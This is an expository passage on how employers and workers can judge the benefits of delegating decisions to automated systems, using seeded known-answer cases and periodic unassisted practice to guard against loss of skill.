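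The best way to judge a measure that increases delegation is to look separately at how people respond to right and wrong outputs, rather than counting greater use as a success in itself. An employer can do this by mixing old cases with known answers into the staff's work, including some that the system gets wrong. If staff follow more of the right outputs but also more of the wrong ones, the employer can use the system's record to work out whether the benefit outweighs the harm. It often will if the system is far better than the staff, but it may not if one kind of error is much more dangerous than the others, even if the total number of errors falls.

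Loss of skill is a harder objection to answer, because the harm comes later. A person who delegates every case gets no practice, so she may become unable to take over when the system breaks down or to notice when it gets worse. Measuring accuracy in the first month will not capture this harm.

But she can practice without acting on her own answers. She could write down her answer to one case in 20 before seeing the system's, and then use the system's answer anyway. This takes time but doesn't reduce accuracy, and once the results are in, she can see how she currently compares with the system. Overruling the system whenever she feels sure is a worse way to stay in practice, because her mistakes affect the outcome and she practices only on cases she already finds easy.

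The amount of practice people need depends on the job. Handling one case in 20 might be enough for someone who reviews invoices, while a pilot who has to take over within seconds needs regular practice at taking over that quickly. Occasional practice is least adequate for beginners, who have no skill to maintain and may need to work through hundreds of cases to acquire one.
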